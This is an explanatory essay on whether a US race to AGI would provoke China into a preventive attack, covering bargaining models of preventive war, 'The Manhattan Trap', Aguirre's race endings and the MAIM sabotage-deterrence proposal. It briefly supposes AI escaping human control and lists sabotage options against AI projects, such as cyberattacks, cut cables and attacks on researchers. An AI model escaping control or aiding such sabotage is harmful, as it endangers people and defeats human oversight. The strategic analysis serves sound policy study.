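# Would a US bid for AGI dominance provoke a preventive attack?

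## What a bid for AGI dominance is and why a rival might attack it

A bid for AGI dominance is a state's attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals and turn that lead into lasting superiority over them. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. In most discussions the bidder is the United States and the rival is China. Some national security analysts argue that such a bid could provoke an attack, because a government that expects a rival to become overwhelmingly strong has a reason to act while it still can.

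Suppose a US programme is about a year away from AGI. Its data centres are visible from space, the president talks about winning, and Chinese intelligence reports that the newest models already do much of the work of designing their successors. Officials in Beijing do not know whether the programme will succeed or how much power success would bring. Waiting could leave Washington able to dictate terms on Taiwan, trade and much else by next year, but acting would risk war with a nuclear power over a project that might have achieved little anyway. Analysts disagree about which course Beijing would choose, and about whether racing is still in the United States' interest given the risk of attack.

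### The terms

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, use AGI in the sense just given. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) uses the term only for systems that would outperform the sharpest human minds at every task, which comes close to what most writers mean by superintelligence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. AGI may already exist under a loose definition, as a few researchers maintain, but it may be years off under a strict one. A government that planned to act when its rival got close to AGI would therefore first have to decide which definition to use.

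Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It could follow AGI quickly if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, with each generation building a better one, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages of this process are arguably visible in how much AI engineering is now done by coding agents, though it acknowledges serious arguments that the process would be slower.

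An official US reference to "super intelligence" is no longer evidence of a project to build superintelligence, because federal agencies now use the term for AI of any kind. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new name more aspirational than accurate.

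A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. A state that can answer any attack by destroying the attacker's cities is difficult to coerce, so the holder would have to be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence were behind them. CNAS adds that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might sometimes fail. But Beijing would have to decide based on what it expected AGI to do, so a mistaken fear could influence its decision as much as a justified one.

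A preventive attack is one made now to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. A pre-emptive attack is one made because the attacker believes the rival is about to strike. Fearon drew the line between them in an article on which much later work builds, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). His picture of pre-emption is two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but neither of whom can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. Their trouble comes from the advantage of shooting first. In the preventive case nobody need be planning to shoot. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. So Beijing would not have to believe that Washington meant to use AGI in a war against China. It would be enough to foresee years of giving way. (Usage is loose. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI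 lead to war* warns of "pre-emptive war", but the commitment problem it stresses is the engine of preventive war.)

### The American push

In November 2024 the Commission, which monitors the US-China relationship for Congress, made 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. The proposed program resembles the wartime atomic bomb project less than its name suggests. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which confers national priority. The Commission can only advise, but foreign governments would probably take note of such a public call from an official body.

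The Trump administration has also used the language of dominance, mostly about AI in general. It released its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes a policy that treats AI supremacy over China as a foundation of national security. In the plan's preamble, quoted in Computer Weekly, Trump wrote that AI could reshape the global balance of power and called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The same day, he signed executive orders to speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI, both of which appear in the government's online summary of the *AI Action Plan*.

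His statements in 2026 tie the technology more closely to victory. In July he told CNBC that whoever was number one would "really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). On 13 September, a day after the head of the AI company Anthropic had urged the industry to slow down, he told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In early December he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world, according to *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) from Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state support.

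A US AI initiative can be reported as more military than it turns out to be. In September, Trump said he was forming an "AI Force" much as he had formed the Space Force. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump Announces New “AI Force”*, took this as a proposal for a new military branch. The Chinese portal china.com's *特朗普称将组建AI部队 加速美军智能化转型* (2026) presented the force as part of an accelerating AI transformation of the US military. The body that Trump unveiled in early October, under the name "Super Intelligence Force", was a four-member team under Jay Clayton set up to coordinate Washington's AI efforts, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026).

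This shows that the United States emphatically says it intends to stay ahead in AI. It is weaker evidence of a bid for AGI dominance, because leaders can talk of winning without committing to anything, and Trump seldom distinguishes AGI from AI in general. Most of the building is also private. Large companies are funding the data centres, and IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026) reports Trump describing a policy of having them build and pay for their own power plants too. The government removes obstacles and encourages them. This makes a bid for dominance hard to distinguish from ordinary business, though a worried official in Beijing might think Washington could take charge of the companies' work once it mattered.

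As of late 2026, American companies lead in AI, by "a lot" according to Trump. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

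### Why a declining state might fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some way to divide what is in dispute that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. The first is that they hide or exaggerate their strength. The second, the commitment problem, is the one that bears on AGI. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so a declining state may prefer to fight now.

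In a made-up example, the United States and China contend over a prize worth 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in all, which they can split in any proportion. China, the declining state, would win a war this year with probability 0.5. Next year the United States has AGI, and China's chance drops to 0.1 and stays there. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on, and each side loses an amount C by fighting.

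If China fights now, it can expect half of 1,000 less the cost of the war, or 500 − C.

If China waits, the most the United States can give it this year is the full 100. The remaining nine years are worth 900, and a war over them would bring China a tenth of that minus the cost of the war, or 90 − C. Washington has no reason to offer more than China could get by fighting. If C is above 90, China would not fight, and Washington need offer nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100 plus the larger of 90 − C and zero.

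Put C at 30. Fighting brings 470 and waiting brings 160, so China attacks.

The war also leaves the United States with an expected 470, so both countries would have been better off if it had let China have 480 over the ten years and kept 520. The United States could offer that deal, with 100 at once and 380 in later instalments. But next year it could cut the 380 to 60, and China would have to accept because it would then have only a one in ten chance of winning a war. Both governments can work this out beforehand, so the offer is worth only 160 to China, even if the United States sincerely intends to pay the full amount.

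Fearon's own model runs for ever and discounts the future, but the reasoning is the same. Write p₁ for the rising state's chance of winning a war now and p₂ for its chance later, c for the declining state's cost of war, and δ for the weight that each state gives to the next period relative to the present one (a number between 0 and 1). A preventive attack is rational for the declining state when

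δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

which says, roughly, that the coming loss of power is too large relative to the cost of fighting.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that preventive wars, pre-emptive wars and wars over strategic territory share the same mechanism. In each, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, suppose China's chance falls only to 0.46 next year, from 0.5. A war next year would then still be worth 384 to it (0.46 times 900, less 30). China could get up to 484 by waiting, compared with 470 by fighting now, so it waits. A long decline in small steps can pass without war where a sudden drop could not. This is why the intelligence explosion is so important to the argument about AGI, and why Rendall and colleagues think a government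 would be especially likely to risk war if it could see one under way on the other side.

Powell's analysis also shows how much depends on who sets the terms after the shift. The example gives the United States all the bargaining power. Powell's upper limit on what a rising state can credibly promise is everything except what it could secure for itself by fighting, which is more generous to China. Next year the United States could secure 810 − C, leaving 90 + C for China. With C at 30, waiting would then bring China 220, and it would still attack. It would stop attacking once C passed 155, compared with 400 if the United States had all the bargaining power.

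On either assumption, an attack makes no sense if the attacker's losses would be high enough, and in a nuclear war they surely would be. The theory predicts that a declining state will attack only if its decline is steep and its losses from war would be low enough. Most of the disagreement about AGI is about how steep the decline would be and how large the losses.

Good information does not solve the problem. The two governments in the example know everything about each other, and neither is greedy or deceived. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. So a hotline or a candid briefing on American AI would not by itself remove China's motive to attack, and might strengthen it. In Fearon's account, the rising state could help by handing over or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. Great powers in the old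 European balance of power did this when they let rivals make compensating gains. Such a deal can be in the rising state's own interest, because it may prevent an attack.

### What the example leaves out

China could only guess whether its chances were about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If they didn't fall, it could still fight next year at even odds over the remaining 900, so waiting could be worth up to 100 + 450 − C. The next table shows how likely the fall must seem to China before attacking is better than waiting, with the example's other assumptions unchanged.

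| Cost of war to each side (C) | Attack now | Wait, and the odds fall | Wait, and they do not | Chance of the fall above which attack pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 470 | 160 | 520 | about 14% |
| 200 | 300 | 100 | 350 | 20% |
| 350 | 150 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 150 | never |
| 450 | 50 | 100 | 100 | never |

If a state expects to lose little in a war, a modest suspicion that its relative power will fall is enough to motivate an attack. The greater the losses it expects, the more confident it must be, and past a certain point no degree of confidence is enough. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers, having no experience of superintelligence, are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. If so, Beijing may think a fall in its power unlikely, and only a form of attack with small expected losses would tempt it.

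The example also allows only all-out war or no action, but real governments have smaller options. Suppose an act of sabotage were certain to hold China's odds at 0.5 for one more year and drew no reprisal. With C at 30, China could collect up to 100 this year and still have the option of a war worth 420 next year. That totals 520 minus the cost of the operation, which is better than war now if the operation costs less than 50. Real sabotage might fail or provoke a response, but the calculation explains why people who find a Chinese missile strike on American data centres absurd may still take Chinese sabotage seriously.

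Historically, the preventive motive has more often contributed to wars than been their main cause. Fearon uses 1914 as an example. German leaders accepted a grave risk of war partly because they feared the growth of Russian power, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and he finds it hard to argue that preventive logic produced the war by itself. He suspects that the motive usually makes a government readier to gamble in a crisis that has other causes. Beijing's choice would be more like the one faced by states whose rivals were about to get nuclear weapons.

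### The forms an attack could take

The mildest form of attack is sabotage, which is covert or deniable damage to a rival's AI project, such as an insider corrupting data or code, a hidden cyber intrusion, or tampering with equipment. An open cyberattack is more serious. The attacker disrupts data centres or their power supply and makes little effort to hide its role. The gravest form is a kinetic strike, which uses physical weapons such as missiles, drones or bombs. The targets in each case are AI infrastructure (data centres, chips, chip factories and power) or the project's people and software. Some targets may be outside the United States. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to become a war.

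Each form of attack has its own C and its own chance of working, so an attacker would in effect choose its C by choosing the form. Sabotage has a low C and is deniable, but it may only cause a delay, and Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether even cyberattacks would work. Missiles would destroy more, but they would hit a nuclear-armed state. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless from outside, though they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it thought the alternative was a rival with a decisive strategic advantage.

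People who accept most of this reasoning still reach four different conclusions. Some think racing is self-defeating, because a more convincing American bid gives China a stronger reason to attack it. Supporters of a proposed regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would use that danger to deter both sides from bidding at all, with each threatening to sabotage the other. A third group thinks an attack is unlikely and would rather make American AI infrastructure and society resilient than reorganise policy around the fear of one. In their RAND paper, Burdette and Demelash also judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Others would press ahead because they consider losing the race the greater danger. They have to account for Burdette and Demelash's further judgement that a preventive war over AGI is more likely to come from a state trying to keep its monopoly than from one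 trying to prevent a rival's.

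## The case that racing invites attack and defeats its own purpose

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence usually argue that whoever builds it first will be able to dominate everyone else, so the United States cannot let China get there first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this premise for the sake of argument and concludes that it gives China as strong a reason to stop an American project as it gives the United States to start one.

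### The argument step by step

On their account, racers make two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. This would take a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep pace with a gradual one, and a way to defeat nuclear deterrents. The other is that governments care most about survival and understand what superintelligence would mean. Katzke and Futerman defend neither assumption, but ask what else follows from them. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

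1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage.
2. Governments put survival first, and China's government knows what superintelligence would do.
3. China will notice a serious American bid before it succeeds.
4. China will therefore see the bid as a threat to its survival.
5. China will have some means of attack that it considers less dangerous than waiting.
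6. An American bid therefore brings a serious risk of attack, and perhaps of a great-power war.
7. The bid was meant to make the United States safer. If restraint would be less dangerous, the bid defeats its own purpose.

The argument depends mainly on premise 5, which supporters of racing need not accept. They can believe that superintelligence will decide the fate of nations and also that a nuclear-armed America is too dangerous to attack.

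Katzke and Futerman concede that full nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for China as letting the American project finish, but they argue that China might hope to keep the war limited. It could target data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and Washington would also have reasons to avoid a nuclear exchange. Their evidence that a government would take this risk is thin. They cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to military conflict, and Russian planners' interest in limited nuclear strikes. But players in a war game don't face the risks of a real war, and China officially renounces the first use of nuclear weapons, although Katzke and Futerman think its recent build-up casts some doubt on that policy.

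An advantage could also be large enough to race for but too small to fight over, because building data centres takes money while bombing them risks war. The argument that racing invites attack is strongest when the expected advantage is total, since a government that expects to lose its independence may accept almost any risk. Supporters of racing could claim that AGI would bring a smaller advantage, but they would then have to give up the idea that coming second is intolerable, which was their reason for haste. Katzke and Futerman would add that the United States can keep a general technological lead without a project to build superintelligence.

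### The size of the lead

China might hold back from attacking if it thought it could win the race. Katzke and Futerman accept this, but point out that the race would have to be dangerously close, with almost all AI resources devoted to speed and no time left for safety.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made an influential case for racing in 2024, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment, use some of that lead to make the AI safe, and negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not launch a preventive war in the meantime. He also seems to assume that Washington could then intimidate Beijing, or disarm and overthrow its government, without unacceptable harm. A lead long enough to make American AI safer would also be the kind most likely to tempt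 China to attack.

### Later versions

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among five catastrophic risks of developing AGI. The risk arises if governments believe AGI would be decisive, even if they are wrong. Solving the alignment problem, which means making AI act as its developers intend, would not help, because China might well fear an American AI more if it were perfectly obedient. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the remedy would have to be political, such as a US-Chinese agreement that gave the loser of the race less reason to fight. They also think a race would leave too little time to reach one.

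They also argue that an attack could stop the winner of the race from gaining a decisive advantage, which may require a large lead as well as being first. In their illustration, the leader might need AI at capability level 30 while its rival is still at level 15. China could keep the gap smaller than that without destroying the American programme, by stealing models, sabotaging training or striking a data centre. They rate AI companies' cybersecurity in 2025 at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means keeping out the best efforts of a powerful state. This vulnerability strengthens premise 5 considerably, because theft and sabotage are much less likely than missiles to start a war.

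But if a decisive advantage is unlikely, China has less reason to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can fully maintain both points only if Beijing overestimates what AGI would do, which could happen. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the editors draw on a chapter by Karl Mueller to argue that fear of a disarming first strike could prompt preventive action even if such a strike is a technical fantasy.

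The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who also works at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, takes the argument furthest. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sees four ways for a race to end:

- Agreement or outside force stops it.
- One side wins and stops the others.
- The racers destroy each other's capacity to race.
- Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

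He does not think anyone could win the race cleanly, because the winner would have to stop everyone else from building the same thing. He argues that using weapons to do this would be war, and that using cyberattacks would lead to war. He dismisses the idea that an AI could persuade rivals to stop or buy them out. If several racers finish at about the same time, they will have had no time for the careful work needed to control what they built. Then either the AI escapes their control or hostile states each command enormously powerful systems, which he thinks also looks like war. He concludes that without an agreement, the race ends either in catastrophic conflict or with AI beyond human control.

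Aguirre also argues that China would have a reason to attack whether or not the United States could control its AI, since a controlled AI would threaten America's adversaries and an uncontrolled one would threaten everyone. He expects a rival government to try theft first and then destruction, perhaps starting by sabotaging training runs or attacking chipmaking. The sabotage and attacks would continue until the countries involved could no longer race or attack.

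The escalation is the weakest part of Aguirre's case. A government whose training run failed might never learn that a rival was responsible, and if it did, it might respond covertly. Aguirre also gives little weight to surrender. A state facing a rival's overwhelming lead might accept poor terms if war would be even worse.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is more concerned with speed. His chapter in the RAND and Perry World House collection warns of "preemptive war", although he describes what is usually called preventive war. During the Cold War, governments had years to absorb the idea of mutual destruction, build contacts between their militaries and agree on confidence-building measures. With AI, Brundage argues, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, and leaders who feared a point of no return might strike on incomplete information. He thinks a massive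 gap in economic growth could alarm a rival enough to attack, even if its nuclear deterrent were not at stake.

Sarah Kreps draws nearly the opposite lesson in the same collection. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. But her argument depends on openness, and a government that feared attack would have good reason to hide its progress.

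### Why the danger may come late

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that sabotage or a strike would plausibly halt work at a data centre almost at once. They were more cautious in their October 2026 paper with Rendall. The three doubted that a state could eliminate a rival's whole programme. They also doubted that leaders would take superintelligence seriously or attack a nuclear power over something that looked harmless.

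They think a leader might still accept a risk of nuclear war if an intelligence explosion were in plain view. Such an explosion would weaken both of the last two doubts, because superintelligence would no longer seem like science fiction and building it would no longer seem harmless. The risk of attack could therefore stay low for most of a race and rise sharply near the end, so years without an attack would be poor evidence that racing was safe.

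Rendall and colleagues also describe how the two sides could misjudge each other and both go to war expecting to win. AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, and tests of what it can do are imprecise, so each government might think itself ahead. A country might even enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its computer systems.

### Taiwan

Katzke and Futerman count chip factories among the likely targets of an attack on a US AI project, which adds to the danger that Rendall and colleagues see in a Taiwan crisis. Destroying or seizing the island's factories would hurt the American AI industry without a strike on American soil, and China already has other reasons to consider force against Taiwan. Even if fear of American AI were not the main cause of such a war, it might persuade Chinese leaders to risk a war they would otherwise have put off. American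 dependence on Taiwan's chips would also give the United States more reason to fight for the island.

A Chinese government that thought the United States was months from superintelligence would gain little by attacking Taiwan's chip factories, though, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. China would have more reason to attack earlier in a race, when the United States still needs several more years of chips. That reason may also grow stronger if China makes more of its own advanced chips, as Brundage thinks it may, because China would then lose less if Taiwan's factories closed.

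### What Beijing would have to believe

China's leaders would have no motive to attack unless they took seriously the possibility that AGI would give the US dominance. But they need not be as sure of this as the Americans who favor racing, because even a modest suspicion can justify an attack that takes few resources and carries little risk.

Katzke and Futerman reply that if China has not understood what superintelligence means, it is not racing, and the United States therefore has no reason to race. That answers people who want to race only because China already is, but people who want American dominance for its own sake, or who fear a Chinese project ten years from now, would see China's inattention as an opportunity. This gap in the argument matters because China does not yet appear to be racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that secrecy and technology controls have not reached the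 level that marked the nuclear arms race.

The outcome depends on what AGI would really do as well as on what Beijing believes.

| | Beijing thinks AGI would be decisive | Beijing does not think so |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI would be decisive** | Great prize, strong motive to attack | Great prize, weak motive to attack |
| **AGI would not be decisive** | No decisive prize, strong motive to attack | No decisive prize, weak motive to attack |

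Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not be decisive (the bottom row), because a state able to destroy some of an invader's cities would remain dangerous to invade, even for an opponent with AGI. If he is right, the main military reason for racing disappears, whatever Beijing thinks. Racing looks most attractive if AGI is decisive and Beijing fails to realise it in time (the top right). If Beijing does realise it in time, racers must hope that China still finds no attack worth the risk.

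Beijing is more likely to notice a bid that the US makes openly. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 essay, which Chinese officials can also read, in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, since it may convince a rival that it has to race too. China could also respond with theft or an attack, and the argument is not enough to predict which response it would choose.

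### Racing quietly

Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could race in secret to avoid provoking an attack. A project on this scale would show up in power use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project.

They also see a dilemma in security. If China can spy on the project, it can steal the results and erase the American lead. If security is good enough to prevent that, China may conclude that force is its only option. Tight security would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, where one attack could do more damage. A supporter of racing could answer that theft takes time, and that a few months might be all the United States needed during an intelligence explosion.

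A milder option is for the US to keep building but stop talking about dominance. This might delay Chinese alarm, but it would not hide the data centres. It is less clear whether China would recognise them as part of a bid for dominance. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out from most civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres, though they acknowledge that new ways of spreading training across many sites could change this. Brundage doubts that anyone can tell from outward signs alone whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work.

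If he is right, China could mistake ordinary commercial growth for a bid for AGI dominance, and the United States could face some risk of attack even if it had decided not to race. This complicates the argument against racing, because restraint would reduce the risk only if Beijing could see it.

### A Chinese bid

The seven steps don't depend on which country is racing. Aguirre says Washington would see a Chinese breakthrough the same way, and he imagines it being similarly alarmed by a project in India or the United Arab Emirates. If the argument is right, a Chinese bid would also defeat its own purpose. In practice, the warning applies first to the United States because it is ahead. But a leading state can also attack to protect its lead, and Burdette and Demelash consider this the more likely danger.

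If China could plausibly stop an American superintelligence project by sabotage or force, the United States could plausibly stop a Chinese one, so racing would not be its only protection. This weakens the common argument that the United States must build superintelligence because China otherwise will.

### Whether restraint would be better

Even a serious risk of attack would not by itself rule out racing, because restraint is also risky. Many racers see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They reason that even a country racing alone would risk war. If it avoided war, it could still lose control of its AI, or the few people who controlled the AI could gain overwhelming power at home.

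In their illustrative example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from restraint and 1 + *p* from racing, so restraint is better once *p* exceeds one in nine. Rough verification might therefore be enough to sustain an agreement. But the result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, restraint would be better only for a country that thought its rival more likely than not to hold back.

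Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a smaller correction to the payoffs that advocates of racing assume. After they allow for the risks of a race and doubts about the prize, mutual restraint and racing alone are both worth 3, a mutual race is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on these numbers it is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore depends on two further claims, that cooperation would bring additional benefits and that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

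Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Dung and Aguirre, tested the idea with a more detailed model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Two states each choose to pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model varies how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be and how uncertain the technology is.

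Racing creates a trust dilemma only under some conditions. When the two competitors are nearly level and fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome. Mutual pausing becomes stable if both fear catastrophe enough, and a smaller prize for the winner makes this easier. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing as concern about AI rises.

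In the model, catastrophe means losing control of AI, and neither state can attack the other. Adding the risk of attack would make racing less attractive if pausing reduced that risk. But under some conditions in the model, the leader pauses while the state behind keeps racing, because it sees a chance to overtake and doesn't fear catastrophe enough to stop.

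## The case that the threat of sabotage can deter a bid for dominance

If governments knew that rivals could wreck a bid for AGI dominance, they might not attempt one. This idea is the basis of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman count that danger as a reason for the United States not to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage can deter every country, and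 that governments can manage it well enough to avoid a war.

### Why rivals would not sit still

MAIM starts from a point Aguirre also makes, that rivals have a reason to intervene whether or not a state can control its superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* adds that the threat of intervention might be enough to stop the project.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they think rivals should most fear an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that runs without human researchers. A country only a few months ahead might use one to leap to superintelligence. They add that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, which is another example of the commitment problem.

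They also expect states to prepare for sabotage long before any leader decides to use it, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and plan to disrupt it. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, since Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in that position might even prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

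### The ladder and its upkeep

Under MAIM, a government would normally start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and physical strikes, and might eventually threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the racer a chance to back down and shows the saboteur whether milder measures are enough. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds other measures China might take, such as hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or assassinating leading researchers. The most extreme on his list is exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the continental United States. He thinks China is much less likely to use the harsher options.

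Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to keep this threat from causing a war:

- Governments tell each other which AI projects they would sabotage and how their responses would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general attack.
- They build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike on one would kill few people.
- They avoid fortifying data centres so heavily that rivals can no longer reach them.
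- They let rivals check what the data centres are doing, with inspections that AI systems could help to carry out.

Leaving one's own data centres exposed to sabotage would resemble what the superpowers did in 1972. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. They also point out a difficulty that the treaty did not have, which is that AI companies would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let a rival government see in and interfere. That range is narrow, and it exists only while criminals are much worse at hacking than governments are.

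Delaney reads *Superintelligence Strategy* as arguing both that states will behave this way by default and that they should try to make the resulting balance more stable. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that launched the paper, says states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". A later version of the same passage describes them as threatening sabotage to deter rivals. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written to introduce the paper, also argues that Washington "must make clear" that a rival's destabilising project will provoke retaliation, and that it should expand its capacity for cyberattack. A threat deters only if the other side thinks someone would carry it out, so describing sabotage as a deterrent is closer to endorsing it than it sounds.

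### Acting first instead of hitting back

Nuclear deterrence works by retaliation. A country with missiles on submarines can wait until it is sure that an attack is real, because enough of them will survive to strike back. A country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM therefore reverses the logic of MAD. Peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides are always preparing one.

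In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and find that MAIM lacks or may lack most of them. The table sets out their comparison, and its last column addresses whether a threat to act first needs each feature.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM | Needed for a threat to act first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | The launch of a nuclear attack | Progress comes in small steps | Yes, at least roughly |
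| Visibility | Incoming missiles show up in time | A rival may hide its project or its abilities | Yes |
| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | Sabotage may be deniable | Not to stop a project, but needed to send a warning |
| Surviving a first strike | Enough weapons remain to retaliate | Unclear | No, as long as the saboteur moves first |
| Success of the strike | Devastation is almost certain | Sabotage may fail or only cause a delay | Yes |
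| Control of the weapon | Missiles do not launch themselves | AI might escape control | No, though it adds to the rival's motive |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know how it works | Governments do not yet think this way | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this applies the standards of retaliation to MAIM. Sabotage can stop a project even if nobody finds out who did it, and a saboteur who acts first doesn't need to survive a blow before responding. They are right about both, which removes two of the seven items. But their point about attribution creates a problem for another of their claims, that a saboteur can use early attacks to warn the racer that it has crossed a line when other communication has failed. This works only if the racer knows that it has been attacked and by whom. A corrupted training run that looks like an engineering failure may delay the United States by a month,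 but it can't serve as a warning. To send one, the saboteur would have to admit responsibility, at least in private, and so give up the deniability that made sabotage less dangerous than open attack.

They themselves compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This is a closer parallel than MAD, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

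Their goal for MAIM is also more modest than MAD's, because MAIM has to hold only for some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify.

### Three claims and two conclusions

Delaney restates the argument as three claims about a scenario in which the United States leads in AI and China may sabotage it. He gives his own estimate of each claim.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
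|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China will act, and will delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

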